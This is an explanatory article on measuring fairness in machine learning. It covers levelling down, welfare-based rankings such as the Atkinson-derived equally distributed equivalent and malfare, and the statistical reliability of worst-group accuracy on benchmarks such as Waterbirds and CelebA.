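Strict egalitarians think that only equality makes one distribution better than another, so they have to prefer Model 3 to Model 2. The best-known argument against this view is the philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection. He argued that if only equality mattered, we should welcome a disaster that brought everyone down to the level of the worst off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a government that ends unequal access to public housing by abolishing public housing. It also describes a lifeboat with three passengers that will sink unless one of them goes overboard, where the only equal outcome is that all three drown.

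Very few egalitarians are strict in this sense. Most are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare. A pluralist can say that Model 3 is better than Model 2 in one respect, because it is more equal, and still consider it much worse overall.

Some critics deny that Model 3 is better in any respect. They argue that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and no user is better off under Model 3. Egalitarians can reply that this principle rules out too much. Many people think it is bad when a murderer escapes justice and lives happily, even if nobody is worse off. But it is harder to believe that a speech recogniser is better in any way because it works equally badly for everyone.

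Prioritarians avoid the problem by giving up equality as a goal. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. A user whose requests fail half the time has a strong claim to a better system, and would have the same claim if nobody else used it. Making the system worse for others does not help that user, so a prioritarian sees no reason to prefer Model 3.

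### How fairness methods level down

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Recall here is the share of future cancer patients whom the system flags. The developer can raise it for Black patients by flagging more borderline cases, but this leads to some unnecessary scans, and eventually there are too many false alarms to go further. If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by flagging fewer white patients. This makes the system miss more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patients.

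Many fairness methods do something similar automatically, because they look for the most accurate model among those that treat groups equally. A rule such as equal recall doesn't set how high recall should be. Reversing the least certain predictions, which both groups have, satisfies the rule with the smallest loss of accuracy. Reversing a prediction that is 50 per cent likely to be right loses nothing on average, while reversing one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses an average of 0.4 correct predictions. The total loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the change in recall. For two similar groups, raising one group's recall by 20 points loses about twice as much accuracy as moving both 10 points towards each other.

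To see how common levelling down is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular software toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit datasets. The gap between men and women narrowed because the worse-served group's rate rose and the other group's fell. The researchers acknowledge that these are not clear cases of levelling down, since one group gained. They criticise the common practice of reporting only the gap, which doesn't show who gained or lost.

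They then tested whether the losses were necessary, using what they call a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group's rate to reach a set level. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help satisfy it. On the Adult income data, the constraint raised women's rate of favourable predictions to the level the equality rule had achieved, without lowering men's rate or the accuracy of predictions about men. Part of the gap remained, and raising women's rate enough to close it reduced accuracy further.

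Requiring a minimum rate of high-income predictions also has problems. More than three quarters of the people in this dataset have the unfavourable label, so a high minimum forces the model to make many mistakes. A model can also satisfy any minimum by predicting a high income for everyone.

### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

Computer vision provides a clearer case. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and penalised them for differences in recall between men and women. As the penalty increased, the gap narrowed, but accuracy fell overall and even for the worst-served group.

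Their explanation is that large neural networks can fit the training images almost perfectly. Both groups then have a recall close to 1 during training, so there is no gap for the penalty to reduce. On new images, the network makes more mistakes for one group than for the other, but most of the methods never measure the gap there.

Fairness penalties can narrow the gap in recall between groups by making the network worse. A classifier that guesses at random has the same recall for every group, so a change that pushes a network towards guessing can reduce the gap. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties do this by adding noise to training. Papers on these methods usually report only the gap and the overall accuracy, which makes the result look like an ordinary trade-off in which one group loses so that another can gain.

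The researchers' own method generates extra training images for whichever group has the lowest accuracy on images held back from training. It was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

However, levelling down is not universal. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) finds that all eight fairness methods it examines on tabular data, such as loan records, lowered selection rates for the privileged group and raised them for the unprivileged group. One method reduced the privileged group's average selection rate from 0.489 to 0.462. In medical imaging, by contrast, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes levelling down as an unsolved problem.

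### Can levelling down be justified?

People sometimes level down on purpose. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in Palmer v. Thompson in 1971. The closure made access to public pools equal, but Black residents gained nowhere to swim. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such decisions also stigmatise people, because they show that a city would rather lose something valuable than share it.

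Officials in Benton County, Oregon, had a better reason for levelling down when they stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. The measure was temporary and was meant to extend marriage to more people. A developer could similarly hold back a system's performance for favoured users to put commercial pressure on a company to fix it for everyone. But that requires a deliberate decision and a plan for ending it, whereas fairness software can level down without anyone having decided to.

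The case for taking something from the best-served people is also stronger when the good is scarce. A college that spends heavily on its most prestigious men's teams may be unable to afford the same for women's teams unless it cuts the men's budget. By contrast, missing more cancers in white patients frees up nothing for Black patients.

### Ranking systems by the equally distributed equivalent

An evaluator can value equality without rewarding levelling down by ranking systems on the equally distributed equivalent, b*, instead of on an inequality index. Rearranging the definition of the Atkinson index gives

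b* = mean × (1 − Atkinson index)

The three models then have the following scores.

| Inequality aversion | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.650 |
| ε = 1 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.650 |
| ε = 2 | 0.8145 | 0.8147 | 0.650 |
| ε = 3 | 0.796 | 0.812 | 0.650 |
| ε = 10 | 0.641 | 0.780 | 0.650 |

Model 1 leads until ε is just below 2, and Model 2 leads from there on. Model 3 overtakes Model 1 at about ε = 9.5, when group C's low success rate dominates Model 1's score, but Model 3 never beats Model 2. If one system is better for some people and worse for nobody, it has the higher b* at every ε.

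Pluralist egalitarians and prioritarians can both accept this ranking. The formula describes a pluralist's view well, since it takes the average benefit and deducts for inequality. But b* also ranks systems in the same order as the sum w(b₁) + … + w(bₙ), which counts each person's benefit separately and gives extra benefit more weight at lower levels, as prioritarians do. The two would choose the same model and disagree only about whether anything about Model 3 is good.

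The choice of index matters more to prioritarians if the evaluator uses the Gini. The mean times (1 − Gini), called the Sen mean, is 0.792 for Model 1 and 0.796 for Model 2. It weights each person according to how many others are ahead of them, which a prioritarian cannot accept, though an egalitarian may.

Some indices don't work in the formula mean × (1 − index) because they can make the score rise when some users lose and nobody gains. Suppose a system has a success rate of 0.2 for nine users and 0.9 for a tenth. GE(2) is 0.302, which gives a score of 0.188. If the developer lowers the tenth user's rate to 0.2, the score rises to 0.200. With the Atkinson index at ε = 2, the same change lowers the score from 0.217 to 0.200, as it should.

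### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Heidari and colleagues reach the same kind of ranking through a thought experiment. They ask developers to choose a model as if they would become one of the people it makes decisions about, without knowing which. The idea comes from Rawls's "veil of ignorance", although Rawls drew a different conclusion from it. Heidari and colleagues assume that people are risk-averse, and score each model by the average of b^(1−ε), with ε between 0 and 1. This average is the expected utility of someone with an equal chance of being any of those people.

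Their example has four models and five people. Models A, B and D were described earlier, and model C gives everyone a benefit of 1.

| Model | Benefits | Mean | b* at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.782 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10, 1.30 | 1.0 | 0.992 |

Ranked by b*, C comes first, followed by D, A and B. Only an extremely cautious person would choose A over D without knowing which of the five people they would be. A's b* is higher than D's only if ε is above about 64, where b* depends almost only on the worst-off person's benefit.

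If two models have the same mean benefit, the one with the lower Atkinson index must have higher welfare at the same ε. This follows from the formula for b*, and Heidari and colleagues prove it as a proposition. They illustrate it with five kinds of classifier trained on COMPAS data about 5,278 defendants. The mean benefits were fairly similar, between 0.89 and 0.97, and welfare and the Atkinson index ranked the classifiers in the same order at ε = 0.2.

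### Training with a minimum level of welfare

The same paper builds welfare into training. For linear regression, the method looks for the model that

minimises Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², subject to (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1)^(1−ε) ≥ τ

The first part is the usual squared error. The second requires average utility to be at least τ, where each person's benefit is ŷ − y + 1. Benefits rise in a straight line with predictions, and utility rises more slowly as benefits grow, which makes the problem convex. A search that keeps improving a convex problem cannot get stuck short of the best solution, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Heidari and colleagues present this as the first practical way to limit inequality between individuals. (A direct limit on the Atkinson index would also be convex here. It requires b* to be at least some fixed share of the mean, and b* is a concave function of benefits.)

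They tested the method on COMPAS, with a slightly modified formula, and on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 American communities used to predict violent crime rates. They reversed the crime figures so that a higher prediction was more favourable. On both datasets, raising τ lowered the Atkinson index, and the index fell faster when ε was higher. The gap between racial groups in how often, or by how much, the model's predictions were too unfavourable fell to zero, but predictions became less accurate.

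On the crime data, however, some other measures improved only temporarily. One measure was based on Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar cases should get similar predictions. As τ rose, violations first became less severe, then returned to their original level. The gap in average predictions between mostly white and mostly non-white communities followed a similar pattern.

This happened because the easiest way to reach a high level of welfare is to raise everyone's prediction by the same amount. Heidari and colleagues prove this for data that a linear model can fit perfectly. If τ is above 1, the best solution adds τ^(1/(1−ε)) − 1 to every prediction, which is 0.21 when ε = 0.5 and τ = 1.1. The constraint therefore makes a perfect model wrong about everybody, even though everyone already had a benefit of 1 and there was no inequality to remove.

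For the same reason, the classifier with the highest welfare gives everyone the favourable label, like the lender that approves every applicant. The benefit function causes this problem by rewarding predictions that are too favourable. Ranking AI systems by the b* of their success rates avoids it, because a system can raise a success rate only by getting more requests right. To keep ŷ − y + 1 as the benefit function, one could instead require the average prediction to equal the average true outcome. This fixes the mean benefit at 1, so a minimum level of welfare becomes an upper limit on the Atkinson index, and the regression problem stays convex.

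### Welfare and malfare

The formula linking b* to the Atkinson index also appears as a lemma in Cousins's paper on fair machine learning. He writes p for 1 − ε and calls b* a power mean, because it is the pth root of the average pth power of the benefits. Cousins shows that power means are the only functions that meet the usual conditions on welfare functions, double when everyone's benefit doubles, and equal 1 when everyone has a benefit of 1. If transfers from better-served to worse-served people must never lower welfare, p cannot be above 1, so ε cannot be negative. Anyone who accepts these conditions must therefore rank systems by b* for some value of ε.

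A common alternative is to maximise the average benefit while keeping an inequality index below a limit. Cousins shows that, with a wide enough choice of models, some limit leads to the same model as maximising b*. But with a limit, a tiny difference in inequality can decide which model is chosen. In his example, three classifiers have average benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The first has no inequality, the second is just under the limit, and the third is just over it. The third is so close to the limit that an evaluator may need an enormous test to find out whether it is allowed.

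Machine learning usually measures losses rather than benefits, so Cousins also defines "malfare", a measure of overall harm. It is a power mean of the groups' losses with p ≥ 1, and lower values are better. At p = 1 it is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the loss of the worst-served group.

Malfare and welfare can rank systems differently. With p = 2, the error rates of the hundred users give a malfare of 0.200 for Model 1, 0.190 for Model 2 and 0.350 for Model 3. Model 2 is therefore best by malfare, whereas Model 1 is best by b* at ε = 1. In Model 1's malfare, a small reduction in errors counts five times as much for a user in group C as for one in group A, because C's error rate is five times as high. In b* at ε = 1, which is calculated from success rates, the same improvement counts only 1.8 times as much.

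Subtracting losses from a constant to turn them into benefits doesn't solve this. The ranking then depends on the constant, and approaches a ranking by the plain average as the constant grows. Some losses also have no upper limit, so no constant is large enough to keep every benefit positive. Malfare is also easier to estimate. If an evaluator knows each group's loss to within 0.01, the malfare is accurate to within 0.01 too.

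Cousins trained classifiers on the Adult data to minimise malfare across five racial groups, with p ranging from 1 to 32. As p increased, training losses generally rose for white and Asian-Pacific Islander people and fell for the other groups. The Black group improved most at first, then the Native American group, only 0.96 per cent of the data, at higher values of p. Minimising malfare therefore helped the people the original model served worst, unlike the penalties on CelebA. The gains for high-risk groups generally carried over to new data, but the classifiers overfitted the smallest groups, so the training results overstated how well they served those groups.

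### How should an evaluator choose ε?

The choice of ε is a value judgement, so no test of a system can determine it, but an evaluator can work out what a given value implies. If Model 2 replaces Model 1, group A loses 3.5 successes for every 1.5 that group C gains. The change is therefore worthwhile if a success for someone in group C counts at least about 2.3 times as much as one for someone in group A. People may find it easier to decide whether it does than to choose a number for ε.

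The economist Arthur Okun suggested a similar test, in which someone carries money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. If one person has twice the benefit of another, a small transfer from the first to the second is worthwhile at ε = 1 even if half of it leaks, and at ε = 2 even if three quarters does.

Researchers can also measure the public's attitudes to risk and inequality, as in the experiments by Cowell and Schokkaert (2001) and by Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) that Heidari and colleagues cite. If the veil of ignorance is the right way to think about fairness, people's aversion to risk could serve as an estimate of ε. But the two attitudes can differ. For example, someone might accept the risk of a less reliable system for themselves, yet object to giving other people bad service to raise the average.

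Even a good estimate for incomes would not necessarily apply to AI systems, because ε depends on the unit of benefit. Suppose a task requires two requests to succeed, and each succeeds independently. The chance of completing the task is then the square of the success rate for a single request. An evaluator who applies ε = 0.5 to the chance of completing the task will rank systems in the same order as one who applies ε = 0 to the success rate, even though only the first seems to care about inequality.

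Experiments can show what people think about inequality, but not whose views should decide or whether those views are right. The users a system serves worst may reasonably want a higher ε than the developer does. An evaluator can report the ε at which the ranking changes, which is just below 2 for Models 1 and 2, instead of choosing a single value. Readers can then see which model ranks higher at the ε they prefer.

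## What does worst-group accuracy measure, and how reliable is it?

Worst-group accuracy applies to groups the extreme case of b*, in which only the lowest benefit counts. The evaluator fixes a list of groups, computes the accuracy for each and reports the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups g of (correct predictions in g / test cases in g)

Worst-group accuracy is easy to explain and has no parameter to choose. But many of the benchmarks researchers report it on do not divide people into groups, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than the lowest true score.

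### Relatives of the minimum

Several other measures use the same list of group scores. The best-to-worst gap is the highest score minus the lowest, and the worst-to-best ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. The mean over groups averages the scores without weighting them by group size. For the three models with a hundred users, these measures give the following results.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
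|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group score | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Mean over groups | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Model 3 scores best on both the gap and the ratio, so a developer can improve either measure by levelling down. Worst-group accuracy can't rise unless the system gets better for somebody. Model 2 has a higher mean over groups than Model 1 but a lower mean over users, because the mean over groups gives each of the ten users in group C seven times the weight of a user in group A.

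### How the benchmarks form groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known benchmark, Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Researchers call such a misleading cue a spurious correlation. In the test images, half of each kind of bird appears on each background.

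The images fall into four groups by label and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In these early experiments, a network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 97.3 per cent of test images on average, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

Most later benchmarks follow the same recipe of crossing a label with a cue.

| Benchmark | Task | Groups |
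|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | 2 labels × 2 backgrounds |
| CelebA | Is this celebrity's hair blond? | 2 labels × 2 genders |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 labels × presence of a negation such as "never" |
| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | 2 labels × 8 identities that a comment may mention |
| UrbanCars | City car or country car? | 2 labels × 2 backgrounds × 2 kinds of nearby object |

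The sixteen CivilComments groups overlap. For example, a harmless comment asking what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing counts in two of them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) merges the eight identities into one yes-or-no feature, which leaves four groups, whereas *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) keeps all sixteen. Both papers report worst-group accuracy, but the two scores are not comparable because merging can hide a classifier's poor performance on a single identity.

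CivilComments is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection that tests how models cope with realistic differences between training and test data. Only some of the ten use a worst group. *WILDS* scores land-use predictions from satellite images by the worst of five world regions, and wealth estimates by their correlation with true wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. For Amazon product reviews, where the task is to predict the star rating, the score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers. For tumour detection, it is the average accuracy on a hospital that the model has not seen.

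### Birds and blond men are not constituencies

*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) describes worst-group accuracy as the standard metric for how much a model relies on spurious attributes. That is a fair description of what most of these benchmarks test, but it doesn't tell us who benefits from a system, since an error such as mistaking a duck in a forest for a landbird leaves nobody worse served.

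Worst-group accuracy on CelebA can differ greatly from accuracy for men as a whole, even though the dataset looks more like a test of fairness because gender is one of the two features that define its groups. In the early experiments, ordinary training scored 94.8 per cent on average but 41.1 per cent in the worst group, which is usually blond men. Only 180 of the 7,715 men in the test set are blond. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, but it would be 97.7 per cent accurate for men and 100 per cent accurate for women. Raising accuracy for blond men from 40 to 80 per cent would raise accuracy for all men by less than one percentage point, and a slightly higher error rate for dark-haired men could cancel that gain.

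CivilComments groups comments by the identities they mention, regardless of who wrote them. High worst-group accuracy indicates that the classifier does not treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. People who write about their own religion or sexuality probably benefit, because a moderation system is less likely to remove their harmless comments. But we cannot tell from the data how often it removes comments by Muslims, for example, compared with comments by everyone else.

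A model that relies on cues can still harm people when the cue depends on who they are or where they live. Medical images carry traces of the scanner that produced them. If most of the cancer patients in the training data went to one hospital, a model may learn to treat traces of that hospital's scanner as a sign of cancer, and then miss cancers in patients who go elsewhere. Measuring worst-group accuracy across combinations of disease and scanner would reveal this problem. To find out whether women are worse served than men, an evaluator should compute accuracy separately for each, and ideally the rates of false positives and false negatives too.

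One advantage of crossing groups with labels is that a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it gets some groups entirely wrong. The lender that approves every applicant therefore scores zero, though it could do well on the inequality index with b = ŷ − y + 1. With two labels, tossing a coin scores about 50 per cent in every group, so a worst-group accuracy near 50 per cent is little better than chance.

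### What the minimum leaves out

Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the size of the worst group. The score can be 0.65 whether that group makes up 1% of users or half of them.

It also does not depend on the accuracy for groups above the minimum, which is why Models 2 and 3 tie. A system with an accuracy of 0.65 for one group and 0.95 for nine others gets the same score as one with 0.65 for all ten.

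Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure differences within groups. Suppose half the members of one group have a success rate of 0.95 and the other half 0.45, while everyone in a second group has 0.65. The first group averages 0.70, so the second counts as the worst group, even though the people the system serves worst are all in the first.

Splitting a group can lower worst-group accuracy but never raise it, because a group's accuracy lies between the accuracies of its parts. The same model will therefore score at least as high when results are reported for three broad age bands as when those bands are split into ten. Two worst-group scores are comparable only if they use the same list of groups. A useful report also names the worst group, since it can differ between models.

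The percentile used for Amazon reviewers avoids some of these problems because it treats each reviewer as a group and a single unlucky reviewer cannot determine the score. But it does not measure how poorly the model performs for reviewers below that percentile. A model could fail 9 per cent of reviewers completely without affecting the score.

### Ten equal groups that look unequal

Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 0.80 for each of ten groups, and the evaluator has 100 test cases per group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04, so some groups will score above 0.80 by chance and others below it. On average, the lowest of the ten scores is about one and a half standard errors below 0.80, and the highest is about as far above it. The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore about 0.74, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores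 is about 0.12, even though the system is equally accurate for every group. The gap exceeds 0.18 about one time in twenty.

The problem gets worse as the groups get smaller. The table divides the same 1,000 test cases into more and more groups, each with a true accuracy of 0.80.

| Groups | Test cases in each | Expected worst-group accuracy | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
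| 5 | 200 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

To bring the expected gap for ten equal groups down to 0.02, the evaluator would need about 3,800 test cases in each.

Chance lowers measured worst-group accuracy by different amounts for different systems, and small test sets put those that treat groups most equally at a disadvantage. Suppose system R has a true accuracy of 0.70 for one group and 0.90 for nine others, while system S has 0.72 for all ten. S has the better worst group, but with 100 test cases per group, R's expected score is 0.70 and S's is only 0.65. This is because any of S's ten groups could plausibly come last, and its score is that of the unluckiest one, whereas only one of R's groups is that close to the bottom.

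The usual benchmarks have few groups, but the smallest of these contain few examples. The margins below are for a single group with a true accuracy of 85 per cent.

| Benchmark | Test cases in the smallest group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 180 | ±5.2 points |
| Waterbirds | 642 | ±2.8 points |
| MultiNLI | 886 | ±2.4 points |

CelebA's test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so one percentage point of accuracy on that group is fewer than two photographs. Papers often report the spread of results over several training runs, which is useful, but every run is tested on the same photographs, so the spread doesn't include the variation due to which photographs happen to be in the test set. That variation matters less when two methods are compared on the same photographs, because an unusually hard one counts against both.

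### Why measures of spread are too high

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the problem affects every common summary of differences between groups. It tests six measures: the gap, the best-to-worst ratio, the largest distance from the mean, the average distance from the mean, the variance and the generalised entropy index. In simulations that split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, all six came out too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

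Chance errors do not cancel in these measures. If a group's score is too high by luck, it moves away from the others, and if it is too low, it also tends to move away from them. For the variance, the size of the effect has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group scores

In the example of ten equal groups, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.0016, so the evaluator should expect to measure a variance of 0.0016. Sampling noise also raises an inequality index over the ten groups. The expected Gini is about 0.025, nearly as high as the 0.029 for Model 2, which has a real 20-point gap between two groups. The mean over groups has no such bias, because errors above and below the true values tend to cancel.

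This can mislead a developer who compares two ways of grouping people. Lum and colleagues give the example of a text classifier tested on 15 age groups and 40 languages. If the true differences are as large across age groups as across languages, and the groups within each list are about the same size, the classifier will appear to discriminate more by language. The developer might then accept lower accuracy for everyone to remove a difference that is mostly noise.

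### A corrected estimate

The formula for the variance also supplies a remedy, which is to subtract the part due to sampling:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

Here Yₖ is the measured accuracy for group k and nₖ is the number of test cases. If the ten groups had a measured variance of 0.0030 and an average sampling variance of 0.0016, the corrected variance would be 0.0014, and the standard deviation between groups would fall from 0.055 to 0.037. Lum and colleagues set the corrected variance to zero if it is negative. The statistician William Cochran introduced the same correction in 1954 for a different purpose.

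The evaluator also needs an interval around the estimate. The bootstrap, a popular method, draws new samples from the test data with replacement, recomputes the measure for each and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. It fails badly here because the test data already contain sampling noise, and redrawing from them adds about as much again. For a group of 50 with an accuracy of 0.80, the variance of the score rises from 0.0032 to 0.0063. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both sources of noise from each bootstrap sample and call the result double-corrected. They checked how often each kind of 95 per cent interval contained the true variance for 100 groups of 50 people.

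| Estimator | All groups truly equal | Groups truly unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 67.6% |
| Double-corrected | 99.7% | 94.9% |

An interval from a method that works should contain the true value in about 95 per cent of simulations, but when all the groups were equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval missed it in all 1,000.

The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared the share of high earners it identified across eight age groups, five racial groups and the 40 combinations of the two. The uncorrected intervals for age and race excluded zero, so an auditor would have reported clear disparities. The double-corrected intervals included zero, which leaves open whether the classifier treats the groups alike.

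The smallest groups remain a problem, and Adult has many of them. The oldest age group makes up 0.1 per cent of the test set, or about 15 people, and the 40 combinations divide them further by race. The estimated sampling variance, Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, is zero whenever a group's measured accuracy is 0 or 1, as it always is for a group with one member. The formula then subtracts nothing, even though accuracy estimates are least certain for the smallest groups.

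Evaluators often drop small groups. Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalise people in those groups. They point to methods that medical researchers use to separate real differences from noise when combining many studies. Many of these methods move each group's estimate towards the overall average, and move it further when the group is small. This reduces false alarms, but it also understates the problem when a system really does fail a small group.

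Subtracting noise from the variance does not give a better estimate of the minimum. To estimate worst-group accuracy, an evaluator can divide the test set in two, find the worst group in one half and report that group's accuracy on the other half. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 0.80, the expected score is 0.80. If the groups differ, the evaluator will sometimes pick the wrong one, so this score is too high on average, while the ordinary minimum is too low. Reporting both gives a rough idea of the range. A permutation test, like the one in the watermark audit, checks whether the gap is larger than random groups would produce.

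### Current vision models

Researchers still use the benchmarks from 2019, though the models have changed. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP represents images and captions in the same numerical space, where an image lies close to captions that fit it. An evaluator can therefore sort photographs without further training, by writing a caption for each category and choosing the caption closest to each photograph, which is called zero-shot classification.

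*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models in this way. It compared their worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars with their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

Average accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.0 and 83.1 per cent, had worst-group scores of 31.2 and 86.4 per cent on UrbanCars. The second, a version of Google's SigLIP, also had the highest worst-group score on CelebA, 89.2 per cent. The table shows how closely each score followed the size of the model and of its training data, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

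| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better on UrbanCars images whose background and nearby object both matched the car (a correlation of 0.52), but hardly better when both conflicted with it (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models use context more, which helps only when the context is reliable.

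They also claim that making a model larger lowers its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average, other things being equal. The evidence for this is weak, because chance could easily produce an average of that size. Across the 26 comparisons behind the figure, accuracy rose in 12 and fell in 13, with changes from −48 to +35 points. It is safer to say that size made no consistent difference. Even the near-zero correlation depends partly on the wording of the captions, and it was 0.19 with a different set.

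They also claim that careful selection of training data raises the UrbanCars score by up to 25 points. That figure compares the best curated dataset with a poor uncurated one of similar size. In another comparison from the same results, models trained on a filtered and an unfiltered collection of about a billion images both averaged 62.0 per cent, while on CelebA the filtered collection led by 81.1 to 52.7 per cent. Filtering may well help, but how much seems to depend on what the filter removes and which cue the benchmark tests.

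### Is simple rebalancing enough?

A neural network first turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer weighs these features to make a decision. A network trained on Waterbirds with standard training usually learns features of both birds and backgrounds, but makes mistakes because it gives the backgrounds too much weight. Last-layer retraining keeps the features and learns new weights from a separate set of images, which takes little compute. If that set contains equal numbers of images from every group, the background no longer helps to predict the label.

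Earlier researchers had reported that retraining helped even when the second set was as unbalanced as the first. Hill and colleagues tested two explanations. The first, that retraining on fresh data leads to a better kind of decision boundary, failed. They then varied the ratio of small to large groups in both stages from 1:20 to 1:1, keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining clearly outperformed ordinary training only when the second set was better balanced than the first.

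Methods that seem to work without group labels therefore probably balance the groups indirectly, for example by balancing the class labels. Blond men make up 0.9 per cent of CelebA's training images. Deleting images of people with other hair colours until the two classes are equally common raises that share to 2.9 per cent, without anyone recording gender. The same step does harm on Waterbirds, where it cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Balancing the groups themselves gave consistently better worst-group scores than balancing class labels, so group labels are still worth collecting, though the developer needs them only for the second, smaller set.

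Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training when they repeated or upweighted examples from small groups throughout, but not when they deleted examples from large ones. Average accuracy barely changed in most of these experiments, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the collapse.

Zaazou and Thomas (*Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, 2026) compare last-layer retraining with a more elaborate method of their own. They paste each bird onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting feature lists, which averages out the backgrounds and keeps the information about the bird. They then train the whole network to produce this averaged list whatever the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for CLIP and for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind.

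| Method | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| New last layer, ordinary training | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| New last layer, more weight on images the model finds hard | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| New last layer, balanced groups | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Zaazou and Thomas's method | 92.1% | 93.2% |

Without adaptation, both models are right about half the time in their worst group. Rebalancing the last layer removes most of these errors, and the elaborate method adds about one percentage point of accuracy. If the worst group is one of the two with 642 test images, that gain is five or six more images classified correctly. Waterbirds is also known to contain some wrong labels, so there may be little room for further improvement.

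The elaborate method has an advantage when the training data contain no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Rebalancing is then impossible, and an ordinary new last layer scores below 25 per cent. Zaazou and Thomas's method still reaches 91.8 per cent with CLIP and 92.7 per cent with SigLIP 2. Part of this gain comes from the extra composite images, since networks trained on them in the ordinary way reached 71.4 and 76.8 per cent. The composites also use the same sources of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds itself, which makes the test easier than a new problem would be.

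They also trained the models to classify people by gender, mostly on pictures of women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The new method beat rebalancing by 75.7 to 66.8 per cent with CLIP and by 75.8 to 71.4 per cent with SigLIP 2. But ordinary training on the extra images reached 73.8 and 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from the images. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that the method can't help with CelebA, because a person's gender can't be cut out of a photograph of them.

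### Language models

There is less evidence for text, and most of it concerns small models. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found that, of the methods it compared on CivilComments, ordinary training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues used BERT-Base, a language model from 2018. On CivilComments, the group balance of the data predicted the model's worst-group accuracy almost perfectly, whether they set that balance in the original training or only in the retraining. On MultiNLI, where the labels are already balanced, ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining that did not use group labels. There too, worst-group accuracy was higher when the large groups kept some of their majority than when all groups were the same size.

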